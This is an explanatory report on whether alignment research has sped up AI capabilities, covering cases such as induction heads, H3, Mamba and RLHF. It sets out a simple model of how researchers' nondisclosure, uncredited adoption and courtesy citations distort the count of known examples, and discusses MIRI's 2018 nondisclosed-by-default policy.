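# How nondisclosure by alignment researchers affects the count of capability advances they have caused

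## The argument from few known examples

Alignment research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It includes interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, and methods for training a system on human judgements of its behaviour. Many researchers took it up because they fear that AI systems will become very powerful before anyone knows how to control them, so they care whether their own results also make AI systems more powerful. For example, a method that gets a language model to follow instructions also makes the model easier to sell, and an engineer who learns how a network retrieves information may see how to build a better network.

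A capability insight is an idea or result that could make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability advance is an actual improvement in AI systems, at any developer, public or private. Some researchers think that certain insights would speed up dangerous AI development if they spread. They call these insights infohazards, though a few prefer "exfohazards" because the danger lies in the information getting out. Some of these researchers tell no one about such insights or share them with only a few people.

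People in the field disagree about how often alignment research leads to capability advances. One argument that it rarely does is that few examples are known. Alignment researchers have published for years, and their critics have had every reason to look for cases in which the work sped AI up. Yet outsiders can trace only a few capability advances to alignment research from public evidence, as one would expect if the effect were small. A researcher who accepts this argument has little reason to hesitate before starting or publishing a project.

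### A request for one example

A short version of the argument began in 2023 under *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote the post to ask people who push the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake to stop, and suggested that they try to understand how modern AI systems work instead. He explicitly exempted alignment researchers who occasionally advance capabilities as a side effect.

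One commenter objected that the two kinds of work cannot be separated so cleanly. The commenter argued that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, and that engineers in fields such as computer graphics make much faster progress because they have tools of that type. Another commenter asked for "one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance" that transparency research (another name for interpretability) had decisively influenced, and did not accept the mere possibility of such influence as evidence. This commenter said the track record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning almost no side effects on capabilities. To check for such effects, the commenter proposed that researchers record a model's general performance and its score on some safety measure, apply the safety method, and see which of the two changes.

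The request is fair to make of anyone who claims that the entanglement is already well known, but it sets a high bar. The advance has to be substantial and at the state of the art, and interpretability has to have been decisive. An interpretability result that saved a team of engineers a month of failed experiments would not qualify, and the engineers would probably not mention it in print. The proposed measurement is similarly limited because it detects a change in the model that the researcher is testing but misses an idea that somebody else uses in a different model two years later.

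One reply gave Hyena, a new design for language models, as the "probably-canonical example". The Hyena paper cites several pieces of interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on induction heads.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that stack many layers of attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a kind of head that they called an induction head. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again some pages later. A head in an early layer has already marked the position of "Potter" as coming just after "Harry". The induction head, which sits in a later layer, finds that position and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. The same mechanism works for any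 pair of words or symbols, so if B followed A earlier, the head predicts B after a new A. Induction heads partly explain how a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

This finding turned up soon afterwards in work on reducing the computation needed for long texts. Attention compares every position with every other, so for a text of N words its computation grows roughly as N². State space models instead carry a running summary of the text forward, and their computation grows roughly as N log N. In December 2022, machine learning researchers published H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), which replaces most of the attention with state space models. As *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* documents, the H3 paper sketches a two-layer attention model that solves "associative recall", a test in which a model reads a list of paired items and must then supply the partner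 of an item that reappears. This is close to what an induction head does, and the H3 paper says that the induction heads paper inspired the sketch. Hyena built on H3, and the Hyena paper thanks Olsson and others for "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) also mentions two capability papers, presumably these, whose authors confirmed that the induction heads work was a core motivation.

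The influence is real, and the people influenced acknowledge it, but its importance is less clear. The writer of the case study doubted that the two papers would shorten the time to very powerful AI by much, or that this type of architecture would become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of them. Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that the papers should not change anyone's mind in either direction. He wrote that authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, and that as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods with human insight built in. Participants in the thread listed some exceptions,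 such as attention, connections that skip layers, and better ways of encoding word order.

Chan's qualification weakens the argument from few examples more than H3 does. Few capability ideas of any origin last, so each one that fades provides little information, but a single one that lasts could have a very large effect. A record of ideas that faded is therefore compatible with a low average impact and also with a small chance of a large one.

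It has also become harder to say that nothing lasting came of H3. State space models stayed in use, and in December 2023 Tri Dao, one of the H3 researchers, and Albert Gu released Mamba. Its basic building block is a simplified version of H3's, and they used an induction heads task as one of their tests. Companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability probably deserves only a small share of the credit, because research on state space models began before anyone had described induction heads. The companies with the strongest models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders cannot check whether those models contain anything descended from H3.

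### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A much larger entry on the list, from outside interpretability, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences. People compare the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

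RLHF came out of alignment research. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped it. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes his later description of it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for doing the work between 2017 and 2020. In the same post, he rejected loosely equating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment.

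RLHF was in commercial use within a few years. OpenAI applied it to language models in a series of papers that ended with InstructGPT, and then to ChatGPT, launched in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later. Other leading companies adopted the method too, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* attributes more to competition than to concern about safety. (An alignment tax is the money, time or performance given up to align a system, so a negative one is a gain.) The same post quotes Anthropic's researchers, who reported in 2022 that their "alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models", though models with fewer than about ten billion parameters lost some capability. A commenter reasonably objected to calling this a free gain, because human raters reward answers for being helpful as well as harmless,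 and it may be only the helpfulness that makes the product better.

Nearly everyone agrees, then, that RLHF improved AI products, but people disagree about how much alignment researchers sped things up by developing it. Christiano thinks it made little difference. He argues that imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good dialogue, works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT trained that way would have had a very similar effect. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, finds this "very suspect" and credits Oliver Habryka, one of the people who run LessWrong, with a good rebuttal. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He reads the finding as saying that the larger model had already been through supervised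 training on examples, which would make the comparison a direct test of Christiano's claim.

The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contain two further comparisons, both inconclusive. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 on the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. One participant had seen head-to-head tests that suggested a real but modest difference, though the two models may also have differed in their underlying data. The second comparison involves Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. If Microsoft built it without RLHF, its failure suggests that the alternatives were not good enough for a product, but the claim that Microsoft did so was an outside observer's guess. Other participants thought that ChatGPT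 owed its success mostly to being free and having a convenient chat window, in which case neither training method explains much of it.

A critic of RLHF guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that most of this was due to RLHF. The critic was assuming total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Those on the other side accepted this and estimated that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money came in a single year. Their estimate for the ChatGPT release as a whole was one to four weeks. The critic answered that money drawn in by ChatGPT goes more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, and should count for three to five times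 as much. That would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

These are individuals' guesses, and nobody in the thread derived them from a worked-out model. They are useful because they show that both sides assume the release sped things up. Saying that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway doesn't help much because, as one participant observed, most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner.

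RLHF is not transparency research, so it does not meet the commenter's request, but it does count against the broader claim that alignment research as a whole does not advance capabilities. Christiano expected the total to be small for a different reason, which does not depend on a list of examples. He argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, that they are not trying to speed it up, and that additional effort in a crowded field brings diminishing returns. This is a sensible starting point, though it applies better to typical projects than to exceptional ones.

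### The case for a large effect

Ngo argues that alignment researchers have contributed more to capabilities than RLHF. He says they played a "major role" in advancing the frontier at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic over the last decade, so much so that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

Dario Amodei, lead author of an early and influential paper on AI safety problems, led the scaling up of GPT-3 at OpenAI. He argued in part that good safety research needed stronger models. John Schulman worked on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that it was alignment work because a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers with alignment motives joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

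According to Ngo, DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models until Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind. Irving and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020, and Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, admitted that he had not expected RLHF to work. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was inventing the thing it proposed to align.

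Much of Ngo's account rests on his memory and on what colleagues told him, although he also draws on books by the journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby. He was present for a good part of what he describes, and he is as hard on his own conduct as on other people's. The larger difficulty is that his history is mostly about alignment researchers, while the argument from few examples is about alignment research. Scaling up GPT-3, for instance, was an engineering project whose leader gave alignment as one of his reasons, rather than an alignment finding that others put to use. Ngo's account provides only RLHF and perhaps WebGPT as examples if we count just findings and methods, but examples no longer seem scarce if we count everything people in the field did under the name of alignment, which includes a good part of the history of language models.

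More recent candidates are all less certain. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal through many steps on its own. AutoGPT's makers had read about the group's tests in OpenAI's published description of GPT-4. The commenter thought this made no more than a few weeks' difference, because plenty of other people were building similar programs. *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites OpenAI's o1 models as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, and not just the final answer, improves both safety and performance. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, so the example depends on the assumption that it rewarded each step.

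Ngo expects two current lines of work to join the list. One is scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. If these methods let companies grade such tasks, the grading will also supply training data for the next models, and Ngo thinks the lack of it may be the next big bottleneck on capabilities. The other is Anthropic's effort to automate alignment research, since a model that is good at alignment research will be good at AI research in general. Both are forecasts, but they concern central parts of the field's current programme, so a long run of harmless results looks less likely than it did when the field mostly studied the internals of small networks.

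### Too weak to help anyone

Hobbhahn and Chan offer a less reassuring explanation than the usual one for why the list of known examples is short. They distinguish several ways interpretability could help capabilities. A study might directly produce a better network. They knew of no case in which making networks more interpretable had also made them more capable, though at least one attempt had caused almost no loss of performance. A study might also give capability researchers an idea, as the induction heads work did. Or interpretability tools might let engineers work faster, for instance by reliably showing whether a network has learned a given concept, so that they can correct the training and try again. The commenter in the 2023 exchange had this last route in mind when comparing interpretability with debugging. It is also the least likely to appear in a list of examples, because engineers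 seldom write papers about experiments that a good tool made unnecessary.

Hobbhahn and Chan observe that, up to 2023, most capability advances had come from high-level insight plus trial and error rather than a detailed understanding of networks. They expect this to change if interpretability succeeds, because they think its value to capabilities is probably proportional to its value for alignment. The lack of capability advances from interpretability so far may then only mean that it is too far behind the state of the art to be useful to anyone. If they are right, the record, though accurate, is a poor guide to future advances.

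Other researchers whose opinions they collected mostly agreed that the field was weak. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, thought it had had fairly little impact on either capabilities or alignment, "mostly because we aren't very good at it". Lucius Bushnaq suggested that proper alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, which the field cannot yet do. He would expect that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Stephen Casper partly disagreed, because many interpretability techniques make a network perform worse at its task. In most existing examples, the more interpretable model is therefore less capable. If that continues, the list of known advances could stay short even as the tools improve.

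A comment on the H3 case study supports the explanation that few examples are known because the research has had little effect. The commenter wrote that interpretability has produced almost no lasting improvements in capabilities, as people like to point out, but just as few in alignment. A field's lack of harmful effects is not very reassuring when it has had little effect of any kind.

The explanation from weakness and the simpler one, that alignment research seldom helps capabilities, both assume that the list of known examples is more or less complete. But examples may be missing because the people who found them withheld them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent of whom disagreed with the statement that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done.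 Most of these researchers, then, would not refuse a project on that ground alone, but whether they would publish the result is a separate decision. Soares's institute has had a rule since 2018 that its results stay internal unless it explicitly decides to release them. The H3 case study proposes that interpretability researchers share their results more privately, but concedes that this might already be common, since "I would not know of most unpublished research". A withheld idea that nobody uses has not advanced capabilities, but if published it might have become the kind of example that the commenter asked for.

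## What is being counted, and where examples are lost

Suppose an alignment researcher finds a cheaper way to train language models and tells nobody. The researcher has made a discovery, but no AI system has improved. If the researcher's employer then uses the method in its next model, a system has improved, but outsiders still cannot cite it as an example. Anyone counting cases has to decide whether to include the unused discovery. Let N be the number of capability insights that alignment researchers have found, and M the number of capability advances those insights have caused. The list of known examples falls short of both numbers, but nondisclosure does not affect the two shortfalls equally.

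### From insight to visible example

In a simple model, a researcher discloses each insight with probability d. Somebody uses a disclosed insight to improve an actual AI system with probability a, and then publicly credits the source with probability c, which makes the case a visible example. A withheld insight improves a system with probability u, either because the researcher's own organisation uses it or because it leaks to somebody who does. Under containment, nobody leaks or uses a withheld insight, so u = 0.

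The expected number of visible examples is

V = N·d·a·c

and the expected number of advances is

M = N·(d·a + (1 − d)·u).

The visible share of the advances is V divided by M:

V/M = d·a·c / (d·a + (1 − d)·u).

If u = 0, the second term in the denominator disappears, d·a cancels, and the share is c. Perfectly contained secrets therefore do not bias the count of advances caused, and the list omits only advances whose adopters gave no credit. But the visible share of the insights, d·a·c, falls as researchers withhold more.

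Suppose alignment researchers have 40 insights (N = 40) and publish half of them (d = 0.5). Developers adopt 4 of the 20 published insights (a = 0.2) and credit 2 of those (c = 0.5). These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones. If nobody uses the 20 withheld insights (u = 0), alignment research has caused 4 advances (M = 4), and half of them are visible. If 6 of the withheld insights improve somebody's system (u = 0.3), M rises to 10, but the list outsiders see still has the same 2 entries.

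As long as containment holds, more secrecy does not change the share of advances that are visible. If researchers published only a tenth of their insights, the expected number of advances would fall from 4 to 0.8 and the expected number of visible examples from 2 to 0.4, so half of the advances would still be visible. The list of visible examples would be shorter because alignment research had done less to speed up AI. As a share of the 40 insights, however, the visible examples would drop from 5 percent to 1 percent.

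How much private use matters depends on how (1 − d)·u compares with d·a. If researchers withhold a tenth of their insights, u = 0.3 adds 1.2 advances to the 7.2 that come from published work, and the visible share falls from 50 percent to about 43. If they withhold half, the visible share falls to 20 percent with the same u. Most obviously, u could be well above zero if a company keeps a finding from its competitors but uses it in its own products. A small nonprofit that trains no large models has few uses for the findings it withholds, so the main risk is that they leak.

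Disclosure comes in degrees, which a single probability does not capture. Hobbhahn and Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, list several: a document sent to a small trusted circle, a post on LessWrong, a preprint, and a conference paper. This report counts work as disclosed if a stranger can read it, so the private document is undisclosed. If an idea from a private document reaches a developer by word of mouth, the resulting advance counts under u.

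### Which number answers which question

Whether alignment research has sped up AI so far is a question about M, and unused insights do not enter into it.

A researcher who wonders whether the field could safely publish everything needs N and a instead. In the example, full publication would lead to N·a = 8 advances, twice the 4 that the field has caused under containment. The count of 4 is low partly because of the caution that full publication would abandon.

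Even 8 is probably too low, because researchers withhold the insights that look most useful for capabilities, and developers would probably adopt those at a higher rate than published ones. If developers would adopt 60 percent of the withheld insights rather than 20 percent, publishing them would add 12 advances instead of 4, for a total of 16.

The arithmetic can also make publication look safer than it is. With u = 0.3, the field causes 10 advances if it withholds half of its insights and only 8 if it publishes them all, because in this version owners use a withheld insight more often than strangers adopt a published one. The count doesn't reflect how many developers benefit from each insight, though every developer can use a published one and private use may benefit just one developer.

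The count also ignores the size of advances. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publishing decisions to account for most of the impact, and warn that someone who has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that publishing a major one will also go well. Their example of a major result is a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. They think it could lead to architectures that need perhaps a tenth of the computing power. M would count such a result as one advance, the same as a small improvement that was forgotten within a year.

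The value of a also depends on when one counts, and it can only rise over time. Someone may still use a published insight that nobody has adopted yet, and its discoverer cannot take it back. A commenter on the same post expected that people would often find out which insights had helped capabilities only years after publication, once the field had worked out what could be done with them.

Some potential examples are lost because researchers drop a project before it produces an insight. Stephen Casper wrote in his contribution to the post that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be good not to work on it. Neel Nanda thought that most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. A project dropped for this reason adds nothing to N or M, so it biases neither count, but it means N understates what the field would find if it stopped worrying about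 capabilities.

The table shows which count includes each outcome, with the numbers from the example. The last two rows are errors, where the list includes a case that isn't an advance caused by alignment research.

| What happens | Adds to N | Adds to M | On the list | Cases if u = 0 | Cases if u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers avoid the project and never find the insight | No | No | No | Outside the 40 | Outside the 40 |
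| Researchers withhold the insight and nobody uses it | Yes | No | No | 20 | 14 |
| Researchers withhold the insight and somebody uses it privately | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 6 |
| Researchers publish the insight and nobody adopts it | Yes | No | No | 16 | 16 |
| A developer adopts the published insight without public credit | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| A developer adopts the published insight and credits it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
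| A paper credits the published insight, but no system improves because of it | Yes | No | Yes, wrongly | Some of the 16 | Some of the 16 |
| Capability work passes for alignment research | No | No | Yes, wrongly | Outside the 40 | Outside the 40 |

### Influence without credit

Even with perfect containment, half of the advances in the example are missing from the list because developers adopted published work without crediting it. The real value of c is unknown, but studies of other fields suggest that credit is often missing. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, examined the content of biogeography articles to identify what had influenced them, and found that most of the influence was uncited. Authors cited some types of influential article but not others, and made extensive use of work that is rarely cited. Biogeography has its own citation habits, so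 this finding can't be used to estimate c, but it is a reason not to assume that c is close to 1.

In a larger study, *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) examined how well patent citations reflect what companies learn from universities and government laboratories. They matched the patents of 676 industrial laboratories to a survey of the laboratories' managers about their use of public research. They found strong evidence of both "errors of omission", where influence leaves no citation, and "errors of commission", where a citation reflects something other than influence. Citations reflected what companies learned from open publications, but missed what they learned through consulting and joint projects with academics. Citations also missed what companies used in their own basic research, which is less likely to end in a patent. In an illustrative analysis, citations substantially understated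 how much public research helped companies innovate.

A patent citation marks the limits of an invention rather than acknowledging an influence, so the size of this error probably does not carry over to machine learning papers, though the pattern is more likely to. Alignment researchers also pass on ideas in conversation and when they change jobs. Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind, which by Richard Ngo's account led to DeepMind's first large language model, would not normally appear in a list of references. Roach and Cohen give reason to doubt the common assumption among people who work with citations that the errors are random and average out. If citations systematically miss private channels, collecting more citations will not reveal them.

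The comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* include a dispute about influence of this kind. One commenter thought that Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had substantially affected capabilities without aiming to, based on what deep learning researchers had said in conversation about who influenced them. Another doubted that Gwern accounted for even 0.1 percent of the variation in capabilities, and the first replied that almost no individual does.

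The same two people disagreed about Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher whose articles appear in machine learning courses. One expected good engineers to rank some of his work among the ten best things to read to get better at their job. The other was willing to bet at even odds that none of it would make the list. Neither had survey data. Even if the first was right, the effect would be very hard to trace, because an engineer who improves a model has little reason to cite an article they read years earlier that shaped how they think about networks.

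The value of c also depends on who adopts the idea. Academics can name their sources in their papers and have good professional reasons to do so. A company that keeps its architecture and training methods secret has nowhere to credit a published paper, even if its engineers took the idea from one. An advance at such a company counts toward M just as an academic one does, but it is much less likely to reach the list.

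Sometimes a paper credits earlier work and readers miss it. Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Crystal*, had language models rank all the references in a paper by their impact on it, and compared the results with human judgements of 1,783 citations. The best version agreed with the human judgements 78.6 percent of the time, while a program that always answered "no impact" would have agreed 67.1 percent of the time. It also missed over a third of the citations that people had marked as showing impact. The citations that every model missed tended to have little text around them or to be grouped with several others. In the passage quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the Hyena paper cites Olsson and colleagues in a group of three references, though the wording there makes the influence clear.

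### Credit without influence

Other errors make the list too long. Authors cite work for many reasons besides having learned from it. They may want to give background, criticise a rival or borrow the authority of a famous name, and they sometimes add a reference under pressure during publication.

The best evidence on how common such courtesy citations are is a 2018 survey, reported in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022), in which authors said how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their own papers. In all, 9,380 authors answered about 17,154 references. About 54 percent of the references had at most a minor influence, such as an extra sentence or two in the discussion. Only 17.6 percent had a major influence, either shaping a core part of the paper, such as its choice of method, or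 motivating the whole project.

References to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect major influence. The estimated chance was 6.2 percent for a paper with one citation, 15.6 percent for one with 1,000 and 20.6 percent for one with 10,000. About 15 percent of the authors contacted finished the survey, and its 15 fields included electrical engineering and telecommunications but not computer science. If machine learning is at all similar, a capability paper's citation of an interpretability paper is weak evidence of major influence by itself.

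Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues (2025), in *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis*, did look at computer science. They had a language model classify 70,000 citations from three fields by whether the citing paper built on the earlier work or tried to correct it, rather than just mentioning it. In computer science, 34 percent of citations did one or the other. The share was 58 percent for cited papers from the last five years, which is probably the better comparison for alignment research because most of it is recent. Both figures are rough, because the classifier was right 69 percent of the time on a test set, and a paper that criticises earlier work and does something else would still count as influenced by it.

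Some references name works that do not exist, so they cannot reflect influence. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with most of the cases in 2025. Invented references should matter little for a list of capability advances, since anyone who tried to trace one back to an alignment paper would find that the paper does not exist. They are more of a problem for automatic counts, which nobody checks entry by entry.

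Alignment research can also influence a paper without causing a capability advance. A new architecture can take its central idea from interpretability and still not improve any system that people use. Chan wrote under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that this was true of the earlier papers that credited interpretability. If he is right, those papers are evidence that N is above zero, but they do not add to M. They show that interpretability produced ideas that capability researchers wanted to try. A list of every acknowledged influence will include some that led to no advance, and so may overstate the number of advances.

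### Capability work under a safety label

The list also grows if it includes work that was never alignment research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety, and they tested how easily this could happen. They combined the results of 26 chat models on standard capability tests, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, into one capability score per model, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

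Two common measures of alignment correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade answers in a conversation, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so by this standard the alignment measures were hardly distinct from tests of capability. A developer could raise its score on either alignment measure just by training a larger model.

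Because of this correlation across models, a better score on an alignment benchmark is poor evidence that the work behind it was alignment research. Anyone who counts every project that its developers call alignment will credit the field with some advances that came from ordinary capability work. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlation does not show that any particular alignment method is really capability work. More capable models may simply be better at giving people what they ask for.

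A definition of alignment research can also be too strict. If it covers only work that leaves capabilities unchanged, the list of capability advances from alignment research is empty by definition. RLHF, for example, would be excluded because it improved capabilities. Classifying projects by their intended purpose avoids this and keeps RLHF in, but it requires judging motives, which are hard to establish for a project like WebGPT. Some of its developers regarded it as alignment work, and it also made a better product.

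The choice of criteria can change a count considerably even when nobody is trying to mislead. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included 80 papers, sorted them into nine approaches, and found none specifically on multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with one another. DeepMind had published papers on such interactions in general, and a looser criterion would have counted them. Because the review covered only published papers, the companies could also have done any amount of unpublished research in a category that appears empty.

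False entries can hide the fact that real advances are missing from the list. Suppose we add one courtesy citation and one mislabelled capability project to the two genuine entries in the example. The list now has four entries, which is the correct number of advances if u = 0, but two of the entries are false and two real advances are still missing. If u = 0.3, the correct number is ten. Someone who checked each entry carefully could remove the two false ones, but to find the missing advances they would need evidence from the developers who adopted an idea without saying so, or from the organisations that withheld it.

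## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2018 policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would no longer publish its research by default. In the announcement, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares wrote that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI called this research "nondisclosed-by-default" and would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. The rule covers results of every kind, including theorems with no conceivable use in an AI product.

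### What stayed internal and what came out

Since 2014 MIRI had worked mainly on the mathematics of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 2017 it began a second programme that relied more on software. One aim was a new foundation for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by changing its internal numbers in many small steps, each slightly reducing its errors. MIRI wanted the alternative to be as broadly applicable, but designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the resulting systems. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than researchers had so far put into software.

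Soares described these aims in a few sentences and wrote that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. He expected most outsiders to see the work as academic. He wrote that the new methods were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), most of its research outside this programme was also nondisclosed by default, though some of it was published. MIRI thought the most interesting public work of 2020 was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory about reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Evan Hubinger also published an overview of 11 proposals for building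 safe advanced AI. None of these looks like a way to make AI systems more powerful, but they are results MIRI chose to release, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Most of the reasons Soares gave for the policy have little to do with capabilities. MIRI thought that AGI might arrive soon, and explaining results to outsiders took time away from finding new ones. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from early drafts. He called MIRI's work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared it to the work of the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into three lines. Soares thought that most scientists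 could reasonably skip the notes and wait for Maxwell's version. He added, as a minor point, that people concentrate better when they are not imagining how their work will look to others.

MIRI also adopted the policy to help its researchers think more freely. They knew that their ideas might help advance AI capabilities and that checking each one took a lot of effort, so many of them shied away from having ideas they had not checked. At retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Soares suspected that the ideas they had been avoiding might include most of the deep ones MIRI was looking for.

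If he was right, a researcher working in private may have risky ideas that they would not have had working in public, and may keep them quiet. The policy could then increase N, the number of capability insights that alignment researchers have found, even as it lowers the share they disclose.

Soares also feared that progress on alignment could spark work on capabilities, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain why he could not rule this out. One of them, interval arithmetic, is a way to control rounding errors in computer calculations. An ordinary program takes one number and returns its approximate square root. With interval arithmetic, the program takes a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds on the answer, so for a number between 2 and 3 it might return a square root between 1.41 and 1.74. This guarantees that the error is no larger than expected, but it does not make the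 calculation faster, so discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares wrote, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were easy enough to communicate.

Probability theory is a more worrying precedent. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and they still shape how researchers think about their algorithms. The contribution is indirect, since probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. A good theory of how to aim an AI system at a goal might advance capability research in the same way. Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance whether MIRI's insights were of this type, because the ideas that follow from an insight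 may take five or ten years to appear, and that this called for caution and possibly very long delays.

Even if MIRI had published an insight like probability theory, it would probably not appear on the list of visible examples, because engineers seldom cite the ideas that shaped how they think.

Soares reasoned that if deep learning was already very close to AGI in 2018, MIRI's research was unlikely to influence capabilities much before AGI arrived. He was not willing to rely on AGI being that close, because people at MIRI disagreed widely about how long it would take.

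### How much an unpublished result reveals

MIRI withheld results for so many reasons that nonpublication is weak evidence that a result would help capabilities. Suppose that 2 percent of the results at each of two organisations are capability insights, and that both withhold 90 percent of those insights. The first publishes everything except what looks dangerous, and so withholds 5 percent of its other results. A result it withholds has about a 27 percent chance of being a capability insight. The second withholds 80 percent of its other results, which lowers the chance to just over 2 percent, barely higher than for a result picked at random. These percentages are illustrative, but MIRI's policy is much closer to the second organisation's.

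A large enough set of withheld results would still include some capability insights. Outsiders don't know how many results MIRI has withheld or what share of them worried anyone.

Some of the worries were false alarms. Soares wrote that the policy had been useful even when staff later decided that their fears were "paranoid or silly", because they could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only before a wider release. He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, about logical induction, a method MIRI researchers had developed before the policy existed for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Salamon recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure that the method was not dangerous before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI did something similar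 with timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, which she considered an even more extreme case. Soares observed that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction by 2018, and he had never expected them to.

These checks suggest that MIRI had a low threshold for worrying. But they can't show how often its worries were unfounded, because outsiders know only about the results that passed. If MIRI had decided that logical induction was dangerous, it would not have published it, and Salamon could not have used it as an example.

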